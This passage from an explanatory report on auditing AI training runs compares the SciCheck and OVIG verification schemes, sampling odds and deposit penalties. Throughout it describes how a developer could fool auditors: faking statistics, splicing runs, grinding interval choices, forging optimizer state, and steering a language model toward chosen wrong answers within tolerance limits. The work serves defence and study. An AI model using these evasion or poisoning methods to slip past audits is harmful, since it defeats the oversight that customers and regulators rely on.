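An audit would be simpler if the developer could submit training statistics instead of checkpoints. *SciCheck* tests this idea alongside re-execution. One scientist publishes a blueprint with the dataset, model design and settings, then trains a model. A second scientist trains a reference model from the same blueprint, and a program learns from that run what normal training looks like. The program examines the statistics the first scientist recorded for every batch, such as the loss and the average and spread of the gradient. The second scientist also re-executes ten random stretches of 50 steps.

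The researchers trained 2,700 models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters to evaluate the framework. The dishonest runs reversed the sign of some gradient values, used corrupted data, or stopped early and faked the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40.

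| Model | F1 score | Honest runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for particle-physics data | 0.966 | 0% |
| Classifier for cat and dog photos | 0.906 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder for handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% |

Re-execution accounted for most of this performance. On its own, it matched the combined scores on the first and third models and scored slightly higher on the second, at 0.922. The statistics alone scored only 0.43 to 0.61, even after the researchers tuned the thresholds for each type of model.

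The statistics detected strong sign reversals well. One of them scales with the square of the average gradient. Reversing the sign of a share $q$ of the gradient values multiplies the average by $1-2q$, so the statistic falls to $(1-2q)^2$ of its normal level, which is 64% for $q = 0.1$ and 16% for $q = 0.3$. With a threshold of 40%, the check caught every run with 30% of the values reversed, but few with 10%.

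The statistics exposed none of the faked runs, because the cheat filled the gap with numbers from their own earlier training. To catch this, *SciCheck* compares each batch's statistics with those from exactly one pass through the data earlier. The verifier rejects the run if more than 5% differ by less than 2% of the usual change from step to step. In the experiments, the cheat added random noise of about 10% of the usual change, and the check never rejected a run. A cheat could also submit statistics from a separate honest run.

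Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because of the reference run. Re-executing the ten stretches took less than 1.5 seconds. For the example run, training the reference model alone would occupy a second cluster of the same size for nine days, enough time for the auditor to re-execute the entire run.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Hardware noise can make a distance-based tolerance very loose. For the photo classifier in *SciCheck*, the tolerance was as high as 0.84 on a scale where a completely faked stretch has an error of 1. One faked run passed even though the verifier checked a partly faked stretch. The cheat had computed 35 of the stretch's 50 steps, which brought the error down to 0.58, below that verifier's limit of 0.65.

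*OVIG* uses gradients to get a stricter test. It is for customers who pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. A committee re-executes a random sample of intervals. At the end of each interval, it computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once with its own weights and once with the provider's, and compares the two gradients value by value. It checks the whole distribution of differences, from smallest to largest, rather than their sum, so a large change in a few values can't be hidden among millions of small ones.

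The researchers set the limits by repeating honest training on ten types of GPU and tripling the largest differences they recorded. They then tested four ways of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with lower precision and altering the input data. The committee caught every attacked interval. When the researchers checked every step, the differences were on average at least 700 times the limit.

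*OVIG* also tests an attack by a provider who knows the verification limits. The provider adds a small multiple of a second gradient that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer, using the largest multiple the verification method allows. The targets were 100 predictions the model was already unsure about. Without verification, the attack changed 86% of them in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. *OVIG*'s method reduced this to zero, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. A test based on the distance between weights also stopped the attack when it checked every step, but 31% of the attacks succeeded with intervals of 400 steps and all of them with 2,000.

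The memory test from Choi and colleagues did not stop this attack at all, and 86% of the predictions still changed. Here too, the researchers used the memory test without the re-execution that the full protocol includes.

With the original limits, before tripling, the committee would have rejected at most 0.43% of honest intervals. When the researchers reused tripled limits on a different dataset, model setup or GPU, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055% and reached 1.1% in the worst case. But the risk grows with each interval audited. If errors are independent, an honest developer with 20 audited intervals has a 1.1% chance of at least one false rejection at the average rate and a 20% chance at the worst-case rate. A single failure should therefore lead to further reruns before anyone accuses the developer.

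Checking 5% of a fine-tuning run with a committee of five added 14.3% to the compute it required, not counting the work of setting the limits. That run trained only about 25 million of the model's weights and used SGD, an optimizer that needs no running averages. Storing Adam's two averages for each weight would roughly triple the size of the checkpoints. The researchers have not tested pre-training a large model with Adam, which is a much bigger job.

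### How many intervals to sample

If a share $s$ of the intervals is false and the auditor re-executes $k$ random ones, the chance of drawing at least one false interval is at least

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, this is 88%. It also explains why some faked runs went undetected in *SciCheck*. With a tenth of the run faked and ten samples, up to $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of faked runs should pass, and the verifier accepted between 31% and 47%, depending on the type of model.

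The formula gives a minimum because an auditor who never picks the same interval twice is slightly more likely to pick a false one. The table shows the exact chances for the example run's 40 intervals, assuming every false interval fails when the auditor re-executes it.

| Intervals re-executed | Time at the developer's speed | 1 false interval | 4 false | 20 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 hours | 10% | 36% | 95% |
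| 10 | 56 hours | 25% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 111 hours | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 222 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch widespread cheating than a single false interval. Shorter intervals reduce the computation needed for an audit. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, the auditor could re-execute 20 of the 4,000 intervals in just over an hour and still have an 88% chance of catching a developer who faked a tenth of the run. But the checkpoints would take up 380 TB, and the chance of finding a single false interval would be only 0.5%.

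Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer repeats a chosen interval, saving checkpoints more often, and the auditor re-executes a few of the shorter pieces. A dishonest developer could then confine the deviation to a single piece, so the auditor should also look for pieces in which the weights moved unusually far.

The developer must not know which intervals the auditor will check until after committing to the whole run. *SciCheck* describes choosing some of them after each pass through the data, so once all ten choices are known, the developer can safely fake everything that follows. If a formula chose the intervals from the developer's digests alone, the developer could change an unimportant value in the records, compute the new choice, and repeat this until the choice avoided the false intervals, much like the retries described earlier. With 4 false intervals out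 of 40 and 20 samples, that would take about 19 attempts and no extra training. *OVIG* adds a public random number that nobody knows until the provider has committed.

A low chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is high enough. In *OVIG*, the provider pays a deposit and loses it if an interval fails. Let $p$ be the chance of catching a cheat, $f$ the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest run, $V$ the benefit of getting away with cheating and $C$ the training cost that it saves. If the developer receives no payment for passing, honesty pays when the penalty $L$ satisfies

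$$L > \frac{C + (1-p)\,V}{p - f}$$

Suppose one hidden interval is worth \$10 million to the developer and saves no training cost. With four samples, $p$ is 0.1, and if $f$ is 0.005, the penalty must exceed about \$95 million. This reasoning also requires a developer who weighs costs and benefits and an auditor who can collect the penalty.

### Why the auditor also needs to compare digests

Re-execution can miss a fraud that comparing digests would catch. Suppose the developer, as in the earlier example, swaps in a model trained on pirated books at step 23,000 and trains it on the declared data from then on. The developer submits the first 23 intervals of the clean run and the last 17 of the swapped-in model's run. All 40 intervals are genuine, so the auditor could re-execute every one and find nothing wrong. But the digest at the end of interval 23 differs from the one at the start of interval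 24. Comparing the digests at all 39 joins between intervals takes a fraction of a second.

*SciCheck* does not make this comparison. It notes that a cheat could submit intervals from one run with the final model of another, but leaves the remedy to a full implementation. Even then, a verifier could compare only the weights, for the reason given earlier.

*OVIG* rules out gaps between attested segments by requiring the provider to commit to a single list of states, with each interval starting from the state that ended the previous one. Each state contains the weights and any optimizer state. The first weights on the list must match the declared initial model, and the last must match the model that the customer receives. Choi and colleagues also use a single list of checkpoints, but define it by weights alone.

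Once every join is closed, a developer can only get from the clean run to the pirated-books model inside the intervals. If they make the whole change in one interval, four random samples have only a 10% chance of finding it, but the weights would jump there, which gives the auditor a reason to re-execute that interval. If they spread the change over ten intervals, the jumps are less obvious, but four random samples have a 70% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

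A few poisoned documents in one interval cause no such jump, so the auditor can rely only on the 10% chance, and the tolerance may still hide them. If the developer trains a copy separately and never returns it to the run, the copy does not appear in any interval, and the auditor needs evidence from outside the records, such as network traffic, to find it.

A single list of states does not fully protect the optimizer state either. Suppose the developer puts forged running averages into checkpoint 23,000 before committing to it. An auditor who re-executes interval 24 loads the forged averages and gets exactly the reported result. Re-executing interval 23 produces the correct weights but different averages, so the auditor notices the forgery only if they draw that interval and compare the averages as well. The gradient test in *OVIG* depends on the weights alone and would miss it. *OVIG* includes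 a separate consistency check for the optimizer state but excludes attacks on that state from its scope.
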